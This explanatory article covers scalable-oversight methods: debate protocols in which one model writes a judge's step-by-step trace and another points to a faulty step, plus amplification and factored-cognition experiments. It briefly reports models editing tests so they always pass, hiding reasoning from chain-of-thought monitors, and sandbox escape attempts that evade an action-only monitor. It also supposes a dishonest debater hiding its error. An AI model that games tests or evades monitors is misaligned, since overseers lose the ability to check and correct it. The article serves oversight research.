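# Overseeing AI by Having Models Simulate a Weaker Judge Step by Step

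## How simulating a judge lets a person check one step

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to grade directly. One family of methods uses two AI models and a person. One model writes out, step by step, the reasoning that a careful human judge would follow to settle a question. The other searches that reasoning for a mistake and points to a single step. The person checks only that step, and the outcome decides which model wins. Researchers have worked out the method mainly in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They intend it mostly for training, where a model is rewarded for winning and human attention is scarce.

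Developers already train language models on human ratings, but a rating is only as good as the rater's understanding of the work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. Yet an expert who read a whole contract would produce only one training label.

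Some work is also too hard to judge, however much time the reader has. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ranked tasks by what a person can still contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success at others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. For still harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the person to notice, even with an explanation attached. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent that carries out an entire social-science project. It might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and build the paper around the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to judge the result directly. Automatic tests have worked well for mathematics and code, but they do not capture every requirement of work like this. Even in coding, models have learned to edit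 the tests so that they always pass.

### A ten-line sum

Suppose a person needs the total of ten numbers, can add two numbers reliably, and has time for only one addition. In the theory, the judge is this same person with unlimited time, whose full and careful work would settle the question. At each step, the judge adds the next number to the running total and writes down the result. One model, called the simulator, carries out this procedure and returns its answer, 174, with a written record of the steps, called the trace.

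| Line | Number added | Total in the trace | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 23 | 46 | 46 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 54 |
| 5 | 31 | 85 | 85 |
| 6 | 17 | 112 | 102 |
| 7 | 6 | 118 | 108 |
| 8 | 25 | 143 | 133 |
| 9 | 12 | 155 | 145 |
| 10 | 19 | 174 | 164 |

The other model, the challenger, works through the same numbers and gets 164. It finds that its totals first differ from the simulator's on line 6, and it names that line. The checker, the person with time for one addition, reads the 85 on line 5, the 17 to be added, and the 112 that the simulator wrote. Since 85 plus 17 is 102, the line is wrong and the challenger wins.

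Lines 7 to 10 also show false totals, but the simulator added correctly on each of them. A challenger that pointed to line 8 would lose, because 118 plus 25 does make 143. To win, it has to point to the line where the simulator made the error.

The checker needs to check only one addition, however long the list, because a trace that ends in a false total must contain at least one line that doesn't follow from the one above it. If every line did follow, the last would hold the true total. A simulator that defends the true total can write a trace with no faulty lines, and then no challenger can beat it. A faulty trace may still end in the true total if two errors cancel, but a simulator with the right answer never needs such a trace.

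The theoretical papers use other names for the same parts. The simulator is prover A or Alice, the challenger is prover B or Bob, and the checker is the verifier V. The judge's procedure is a machine M, and the trace is a transcript.

### Steps that a person can check alone

This method works only if the checker can test a line without reading the rest. In the sum, each line depends on two entries, the previous total and the next number. If the simulator had written only that the ten numbers add up to 174, the checker would have had to redo the whole sum. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call the entries that a step depends on its "relevant coordinates", and in their protocol the challenger names them along with the disputed step. The number of relevant coordinates is small and fixed for an ordinary computation, but for a step that involves asking a person a question, it can be as large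 as the length of the question.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler case, a logic circuit in which every gate has two inputs. The checker looks up the values the simulator gave for a gate and its two inputs, and checks them against the rule for that type of gate. The checker will see a contradiction between two distant parts of a trace only if some step of the procedure compares them, so whoever writes the judge's procedure has to include that comparison as its own step.

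A review of research studies has the same structure, but its steps are harder. The 2023 paper uses the example of a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Suppose the judge's procedure for this review has 1,024 steps. Some are plain arithmetic, while others require deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. If the simulator drops a study for such a flaw and the challenger objects, the checker reads the criterion and the text the simulator quoted from that study, but doesn't read the other studies.

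### Time, memory and human judgement

Complexity theorists classify a procedure by how its running time grows with the size *n* of the question. Polynomial time means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential time means growth like 2ⁿ, which doubles each time *n* increases by one. At *n* = 10, *n*² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is roughly 10³⁰, too many steps for a computer to finish in practice. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for what is feasible.

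The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a procedure can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those where every yes answer has a solution that a procedure can check in polynomial time, even if the solution is hard to find. PSPACE contains those that a procedure can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. Irving and colleagues matched P to supervision by a person who demonstrates the answer, NP to supervision by a person who judges an answer on sight, and PSPACE to supervision by a person who judges a debate between two models.

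Irving and colleagues give the example of a PSPACE problem in which the task is to count the primes among all numbers of up to *n* bits. Testing one number is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them. In a debate, Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the overall count is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about *n* rounds a single number remains for the judge to test. The judge does very little work, but Alice must know the counts to answer honestly, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. Real models can't do that much computation when *n* is large, so the 2023 paper proposes doubly-efficient debate, in which honest models need only polynomial time and the checker needs far less than they do.

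None of these classes covers questions that no formula can answer, such as "Does this study have a clear flaw?", so the theory represents human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle can also supply search results or sensor readings. When the simulator or the challenger needs an answer from the oracle, it predicts what a person would say, while a real person answers the checker's questions, called queries. The human time needed during training is therefore measured by the number of queries the checker makes, however often the models use their own predictions.

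With an oracle, NP covers the problems whose proposed solutions a person could verify with a polynomial number of separate judgements. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider these arguably the most important problems for safety, since they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will work.

A sound debate protocol must provide two guarantees, both against opponents with unlimited computing power. Completeness means that when the true answer is yes, an honest simulator wins with probability at least *c* against every possible challenger. Soundness means that when the true answer is no, no simulator wins with probability above *s* against an honest challenger. *c* must be above one half and *s* below it. In the ten-line sum, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0 because addition involves no chance. Human judgement varies, which brings *c* and *s* closer together, but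 repeating the protocol and taking the majority result widens the gap again.

### Why the models have to compete

Without a challenger, a checker reading the trace would have to guess which step to examine. If one of 1,024 steps is wrong, a random pick has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. The simulator is rewarded when the checker accepts the answer, so the checker relies on the challenger, which is rewarded for finding the error.

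Complexity theory has well-known methods for checking a single untrusted prover. The theorem IP = PSPACE lets a polynomial-time verifier confirm any PSPACE computation by questioning one all-powerful prover. The PCP theorem lets a verifier gain evidence about a long proof by reading three bits of a suitable encoding. These methods need an exact mathematical description of the computation. They usually translate it into algebra and then question the prover about values that have no meaning in the original problem. A person can judge whether a study is flawed but can't answer a question about a point in an algebraic field that corresponds to no study. As the 2023 paper points out, both theorems become false once the computation can consult a black box. Adding a second, competing prover makes efficient checking possible again.

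In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) studied when one model can prove a result on its own. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the checker has to verify them all. Chen and colleagues showed that one prover is enough when a small share of wrong answers wouldn't change the result, because spot checks catch any fraud large enough to change it.

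They also object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. The objection about ability is weaker against the 2023 protocols, where the honest challenger needs to run the judge's procedure only once to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The objection about truthfulness is stronger. If the challenger misses the wrong step, or has learned that it is rewarded for staying silent, the person has nothing to check. Irving and colleagues based their whole proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they said that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

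### The trace and the model's own reasoning

A trace can look much like a chain of thought, the text that many current models write before they answer. An overseer reads a chain of thought to find out how the model reached its decision. Each line of a trace instead states what the judge's procedure would yield at that point, so the trace has to be correct but need not reveal how the simulator produced it. In the ten-line sum, the simulator may have used a calculator or worked backwards from a total it already had. The checker can confirm that 85 plus 17 is 102 without knowing which method it used.

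This matters more now that chains of thought are becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when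 instructed to, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Monitoring only a model's actions does not make up for the loss. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, 45 per cent of the escape attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models the share was below 15 per cent. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos refused to try. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. The study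 treats both measures as imperfect proxies but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Checking a trace avoids this weakness, because whether a line is false doesn't depend on what the model was privately computing. It does not replace monitoring, because the protocol settles only questions for which someone can write down a judge's procedure, and an agent moving through a computer network doesn't present such a question. Silent reasoning may also help a dishonest simulator place its error where the challenger is least likely to look.

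### From debate to single-step checking

This line of work began in 2018, when Irving and colleagues proposed debate and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, which builds a stronger overseer by splitting questions into parts for a model to answer. By 2020 Barnes and Christiano had added cross-examination, which questions separate copies of a model that cannot coordinate their answers, and had described obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither model can feasibly locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in November 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their conference slides list what earlier theory had left out: human judgement is noisy and expensive, debaters have limited computing power, and the honest strategy ought to win even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and co-authors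 introduced prover-estimator debate, which avoids obfuscated arguments when the arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in their parts rarely change the conclusion. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how little of a debate the checker must read. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses the 2023 protocol as a worked example, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) takes a limit on proving a solution correct while keeping it secret and extends it to debate. In October 2026 Li and colleagues gave a simpler protocol for stable arguments and proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on them.

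## Writing the judge's work as small steps

Before either model can start, someone has to turn the question "Would a careful judge approve this answer?" into instructions that a person could follow one at a time. Rules in plain language are enough. For the caffeine review, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a researcher's plan that is roughly this:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
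2. Drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign participants to groups by chance) that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to look for features of the studies that explain why their results differ.

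The second instruction alone could cover a hundred studies, which is far too much for a checker to test at once. So the judge's procedure has to divide the plan further, into lines that each record one small result.

### The caffeine review in 1,024 lines

Suppose the search finds 100 studies and 20 of them meet the criteria. The review could then run as follows.

| Lines | Work | Number of lines |
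|---|---|---|
| 1–800 | Screen 100 studies, 8 lines each | 800 |
| 801–960 | Extract the results of the 20 that pass, 8 lines each | 160 |
| 961–1,000 | Combine the 20 results | 40 |
| 1,001–1,023 | Meta-regression | 23 |
| 1,024 | State the answer | 1 |

Study 37 takes up lines 289 to 296.

| Line | What the line records | Type of step | What the checker reads in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 | The 37th study in the search results | Oracle query (search) | The search terms |
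| 290 | Whether it concerns caffeine and learning in college students | Oracle query (person) | Its title and abstract |
| 291 | The passages that describe its methods | Mechanical | The quotations and the pages they came from |
| 292 | Whether it assigned participants at random | Oracle query (person) | Line 291 |
| 293 | Whether it measured final exam performance | Oracle query (person) | Line 291 |
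| 294 | Whether it lasted at least six weeks | Mechanical | The duration given in line 291 |
| 295 | Whether it has a clear methodological flaw | Oracle query (person) | The criterion and line 291 |
| 296 | Include or exclude | Mechanical | Lines 290 and 292–295 |

Anyone who knows the rule can confirm a mechanical line. For instance, line 296 must be "include" if lines 290 and 292 to 294 are "yes" and line 295 is "no". The other lines need the oracle, which is a search engine for line 289 and a person for the rest. Screening alone involves 400 human judgements, four for each study, but people only have to make the one in dispute. The checker may ask several people, because their answers vary.

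The steps are even smaller in the formal theory. The machine M is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and each of its steps adds one bit to the trace. In the theorems, *T* is the number of steps. In the review, each line counts as one step, so *T* is 1,024.

### What each step may draw on

The last column of the table lists each line's relevant coordinates. Whoever writes the procedure chooses them, and a poor choice can let a dishonest simulator win. Suppose study 37 has a serious flaw, and the simulator leaves the paragraph that reveals it out of line 291. Line 295 then reads "no clear flaw", which is correct given line 291, so a challenger that disputes line 295 loses. The challenger can win by disputing line 291 instead, but only if the instructions require that line to quote every passage about methods. Otherwise the trace contains no false line, and the review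 still includes a bad study.

Missing passages were the main problem when the research group Ought built procedures much like this one. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) used a long-outdated language model to answer questions about medical trials. The starting procedure picked the most relevant paragraph in a paper and answered from it alone. The researchers compared its answers with known ones, looked through the trace for the step that had failed, rewrote that step and tried again.

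One question was whether a trial had used a placebo, a dummy treatment given for comparison. The starting procedure was right for 71% of 48 test trials. The other 14 all had a placebo, but the first step had missed the passage that showed this most clearly. Accuracy rose to 98% when the procedure tried to answer the question from each paragraph and then combined the answers. A simple keyword search reached 94%, so this question needed little reasoning. When the task was to describe the placebo, keyword search reached only 10%, while revising the procedure raised its accuracy from 25% to 65% of 20 trials. Reppert and colleagues also raised accuracy from 53% to 70% on how well participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers in language processing. They could find the faulty steps because they already knew the right answers, but someone writing a procedure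 for a new question would not know them.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose when a step is given too little information. They split mathematics problems into a fixed series of steps and ran each series twice. In one version, every step after the first received only the previous step's output. In the other, every step also received the original problem. They tested 21 open-weight models on 200 problems from each of two benchmarks. In the worst case, Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second. It solved 79.5% when it answered in a single call, so splitting the work lowered accuracy by 24 points even when each step received the problem. Newer models lose accuracy too. Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points when its later steps didn't receive the problem.

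Much of the loss came from steps that condensed the problem into a list of numbers. When Bu and colleagues instructed the model in such a step to also keep "every relationship stated between them", Gemma 3's loss in a three-step version fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. When they gave the problem again to only one later step, giving it to the step right after the summary helped most. In the caffeine review, that means letting line 295 draw on the study itself as well as on the quotations in line 291, which gives the checker more to read.

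### When the simulator also writes the plan

So far the researcher has written the plan. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a 2025 survey, notes that a plan written by people saves the model from planning and makes its behaviour more consistent, but can't adapt to the particular case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the researcher only asks the question, and the simulator proposes a plan, justifies it step by step, and then carries it out.

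In complexity theory, a witness is a proposed solution that someone can check. Here it consists of the plan and its justification. The judge's procedure is now to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then to execute the plan. This adds some lines to the start of the trace, such as one that records whether six weeks is long enough for an effect on exams to appear. These lines would be in addition to the 1,024 lines of the review with a fixed plan. The challenger can dispute either a line of the plan or a line of its execution.

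Theorem 7.1 covers questions in NP with an oracle when human answers don't vary. The answer to such a question is yes exactly when some witness would pass the judge's procedure. If the answer is yes, an honest simulator can offer a valid witness and defend it. If the answer is no, every witness fails, so an honest challenger can find a wrong step in any trace that ends in approval, as in the ten-line sum.

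The theorem also limits the computation. Once they have the witness, the honest models need time roughly proportional to *T*. The checker needs a fixed number of oracle queries and time proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of the longest query. The logarithm comes from the positions of the entries the checker looks up. A position in a 1,024-line trace takes 10 bits, and doubling the trace adds one more. Theorem 7.2 gives a similar result for human answers that vary, provided that small shifts in those answers don't change the outcome much. The honest side then wins at least three times in five.

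Neither theorem includes the time needed to find the witness. A good research plan may be very hard to invent even if it is easy to check, and the simulator has to invent it before the guarantee applies. Losing also doesn't settle the underlying question. The checker should reject a bad plan from the simulator even if caffeine does help students learn, because the dispute is only about that plan.

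It is harder to handle two defensible plans that give opposite answers. Suppose caffeine seems to help in six-week trials but not in twelve-week trials. If both plans would pass the procedure, the simulator can determine the answer by choosing between them. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it counts the answer as yes if any witness passes. The procedure itself has to require a line that gives a reason for preferring six weeks to twelve, so that the challenger can dispute it.

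With or without a witness, the protocol needs an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The argument also has to be short enough for the simulator to write out completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a key requirement, and limitation" of their results. They point out that a very capable system might reach an answer by a feasible computation that has no human-checkable record of feasible length. For example, a model might use faint patterns across thousands of papers to predict correctly that a study won't replicate. If it couldn't put those patterns into words, there would be no trace for a person to check.

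### How large a step should be

Small steps seem better under the bounds in Theorem 7.1. Splitting every line into two shorter ones would roughly double the models' work, but the checker would have less to judge and only slightly longer positions to look up. This works as long as the shorter lines still make sense by themselves.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how well very small steps can work. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of completing even 1,024 moves without error.

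Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call, which saw only what it needed for that move. They sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million moves, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 99% of the time. In the experiment, fairly small models completed the whole task without error.

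The puzzle is unusually easy to divide, however, because the position of the disks and a fixed strategy determine the next move, and the researchers supplied the steps in advance. Also, voting helps only when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model usually misreads a certain kind of study, voting will select the misreading.

Tax decisions are closer to a literature review. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, had models work out the value-added tax on 40 invented cross-border sales, with five attempts at each. Every sale required five linked decisions, including which country's rules applied and who owed the tax. Santos varied only how many separate workers shared the decisions, keeping the model and tools the same. A single worker was right 72% of the time, and five workers with one decision each were right 77% of the time. Two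 intermediate divisions each reached 83%. The single worker tended to go wrong early, in choosing the country, while the five narrow workers tended to go wrong at the last decision, which depended on all the others. The study was small, and the intermediate divisions' lead over the five narrow workers did not meet the threshold Santos had set in advance. Santos also inserted a false record in the correct format, which harmed the finest divisions most.

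A possible explanation is that a model that handles the whole task loses accuracy as its context fills up, while a system that divides the task loses information each time one part summarises its work for the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of these losses, in which splitting the work helps only when the task is deep enough. According to the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), the best step size is still an open question and may depend on the size of the model.

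These protocols also need a person to be able to judge the step, which a detailed record doesn't guarantee. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. When the display listed all the agent's steps with summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This is a reason to have a challenger direct the person to one line, and to keep that line small.

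### Experiments on dividing work between people

Ought studied whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into parts that someone can handle without knowing the rest, and called this research programme factored cognition. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe a test from late 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. Each spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem and then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen it. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

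The result is weak evidence against splitting, because the players had little practice and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. But the longest chain, with 41 players, failed in an informative way: a single wrong line of code remained at the end. The relay players had to do the challenger's work of finding the mistake as well as the checker's work of judging it. Ten minutes was too short to find the mistake, but might well have been enough to judge that line if someone had pointed to it.

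Ought (2020) later tested checking on its own. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, using subclaims and quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. An argument failed if any of its steps failed, much as a trace fails if one of its lines is wrong.

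The experiment collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time, about what guessing would give. Accuracy was 65% when judges also saw direct quotations, and 69% when they saw subclaims as well. Ought chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the data, and with other cut-offs the accuracy for arguments with subclaims fell to between 55% and 59%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

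Under the settings that Ought used to study the errors, the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight cases they did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing, and eight cases involved steps that were too complex. A few also involved ambiguous or figurative wording, which causes trouble in debates between people too. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but none showed that the excitement was about the politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

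The second expert could answer only with quotations, so couldn't explain what was missing. The challenger in the 2023 protocol can't explain the problem either, since it only points to the step. The step therefore has to be small enough for the checker to see the gap without an explanation.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into an average of 8.86 parts. People answered the roughly 20% of parts where its confidence was lowest, and the model then combined all the answers. On questions where the model had low confidence, accuracy rose by 25 points for long reading passages, 18 for a very difficult academic exam and 10 for factual searches, but fell by 41.7 points for graduate-level science. The test set had only 122 questions, so each of these figures is based on few questions. The participants were also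 not experts.

Accuracy did not change on any of three deception-detection tests. The model had split the conversations by topic, for instance into questions about gardening advice, and none of the questions was about whether the AI in the conversation was acting suspiciously. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats as unresolved which tasks can be split usefully and how to keep the original question in view. A trace could fail in the same way if every line were correct but the review answered a different question. When the simulator writes the plan, the judge's procedure should therefore include a line that compares the plan with the researcher's question.

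### Judgement that resists splitting

Some expert judgement may not divide into steps. An experienced statistician can read a trial report and distrust it without being able to point to a bad sentence. Ought's film reviews include a milder example, a paragraph about a heroine who suffers one small indignity after another. No single sentence gives much evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 cases in which judges rejected a true claim.

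One reply is that the protocol doesn't require anyone to explain a judgement. An oracle query can ask for an overall impression of anything a person has time to read. Ought's experts had to rely on short quotations, but a query could include the whole paragraph and ask whether the reviewer liked the film. The query on line 295 could include the complete trial report and ask the statistician only for a verdict.

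Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, accept that some parts of a task will stay "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear criteria and experts may disagree about them. They argue that splitting the task is still worthwhile if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of AI alignment research.

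These replies don't cover judgements about more material than one person can read. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that support the same conclusion but share a hidden assumption. Someone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. The 20 caffeine trials could have a similar problem if their exams all rewarded alertness more than learning. The combined result could then be misleading even if every screening line was correct.

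The procedure could include a line about exam design, if its author thought of it. It could also compare every pair of the 20 trials for shared weaknesses, which would take 190 comparisons. But Bowkis and colleagues note that papers can be related as a group even when no two are correlated, and 20 trials can form more than a million groups of three or more.

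## Training a model to simulate the judge

Screening the studies in the caffeine review produces 400 lines that record what a person would say, and the simulator has to predict all of them, since only the checker's queries go to a real person. The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming both models can query the oracle freely and get its real answer. In practice, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the models rely on what they learned about human judgement in pretraining or in earlier rounds of the protocol. After training, the two models still run the protocol, but nobody answers queries, and the user trusts the simulator's answer unless the challenger points out a flaw.

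The method therefore depends on the quality of these predictions. Suppose a statistician would find a clear flaw in study 37, but the simulator predicts "no clear flaw" on line 295. If the challenger predicts the statistician correctly, it disputes the line, and during training the statistician's verdict counts against the simulator. If the challenger makes the same wrong prediction, it has no reason to dispute the line, and the error stays in the review. The two models may well share errors, because both may start as copies of one pretrained model.

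A developer can teach a model to make single judgements by showing it many examples. Teaching it to give the result of a long procedure is harder, because no person has time to carry out the procedure and supply the right answer, and amplification was designed for that case.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

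1. H receives a question, asks X a series of subquestions and combines X's answers into an answer to the original question.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn only from questions H can answer alone. Once X can answer those, H can use X's help on slightly harder questions, which X learns next.

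In one of the test tasks, a rule called a permutation sends each of 64 items to one of 64 places, and the question is where an item ends up after, for example, 13 applications. H asks X where the item is after 6 applications, then asks where an item starting from that place would be after 6 more, and looks up the final move. X learns in stages, starting with 2 or 3 applications, which H can work out by looking up single moves. It then moves on to 4 to 7 applications, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

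Christiano and colleagues tried five such tasks. They used a short program as H, and the table shows how often they had to call it.

| Task | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation up to 63 times | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
| Find a variable's value in a chain of 64 definitions | Find the values of the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a given point | Find a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
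| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over every input that fits a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, then add the two sums | 10,000 |

For comparison, training the same kind of model directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, far more than a human expert could supply. Amplification reached similar accuracy with at worst a modest slowdown, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed so few calls to H because H′ had to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which is much simpler than solving the tasks.

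These results show that the loop can work without any outside source of correct answers. But each task had a known way of splitting it and a program that never made a mistake, so the results don't show that the loop works with people, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. Even under these conditions, X was always less accurate than the combination of H′ and X that it was imitating, and accuracy dropped slightly with each level of splitting, since one answer depends on several others being right.

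The two models also learn different things. H′ predicts what a person would do next with the information in front of them, which is close to what an oracle line in a trace requires. X learns to give the final answer directly, perhaps by a completely different route from the one H would take. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be inefficient. But a simulator that has learned only to give answers can't produce a trace when the challenger asks for one, so a developer would have to keep H′ or train X to write out the steps as well.

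### Summarising novels

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of amplification with real people. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes how they trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. People can judge such summaries, but only slowly. Workers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. For most books this took three rounds of combining. To help it follow the story, the model also received its own summaries of the preceding text.

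Workers supervised one of these small tasks at a time. They wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, and later chose the better of two summaries the model had written. Wu and colleagues trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward to train the first. Each small task took a worker less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book, so the time spent on about 100,000 small-task labels would have produced at most 2,000 summaries of whole books.

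For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that GPT-3 had never seen. Two workers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average and often read like a list of events.

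The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text. More training at the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. They found that workers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so human feedback became less reliable at the top of the tree, where errors from below had accumulated.

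GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, whereas current models can read a whole novel, so nobody needs this method today just to fit a book into a model. But a person still needs 12 hours to read the book.

### Combining every part, with no opponent

Amplification uses all the answers to its subquestions, and no model is assigned to find bad ones. In the caffeine review, an amplified model would generate a subquestion about each of the 100 studies and combine the answers. If the answer about study 37 was wrong, it would still be included in the combined result.

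Wu and colleagues give an example from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Workers who judged summaries at the next level were told to treat the summaries below as correct, so they would have given a good rating to a summary that faithfully repeated this mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting workers consult the original text might have reduced such errors.

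Under the challenge protocol, by contrast, a challenger that had read the chapter could trace the false claim down the same tree to the passage where it began, and a person would look only at that passage and its summary. But the passage is ambiguous on its own, so the challenger would win only if the judge's procedure allowed the passage to be interpreted using the rest of the scene.

The lack of an opponent also has an advantage. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, X learns by imitation, so it gains nothing from hiding a mistake, whereas a simulator rewarded for winning does. This advantage may not last, because Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to turn the amplified answers into a reward for X to maximise. In experiments summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people and models judged less accurately when they heard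 one advocate, who had the wrong side half the time, than when they heard two opposing advocates. The lone advocate caused many of the human errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

The two methods can also work together. Amplification can train a simulator on procedures that no person could complete, and the challenge protocol can check the simulator's trace.

### What later work has added

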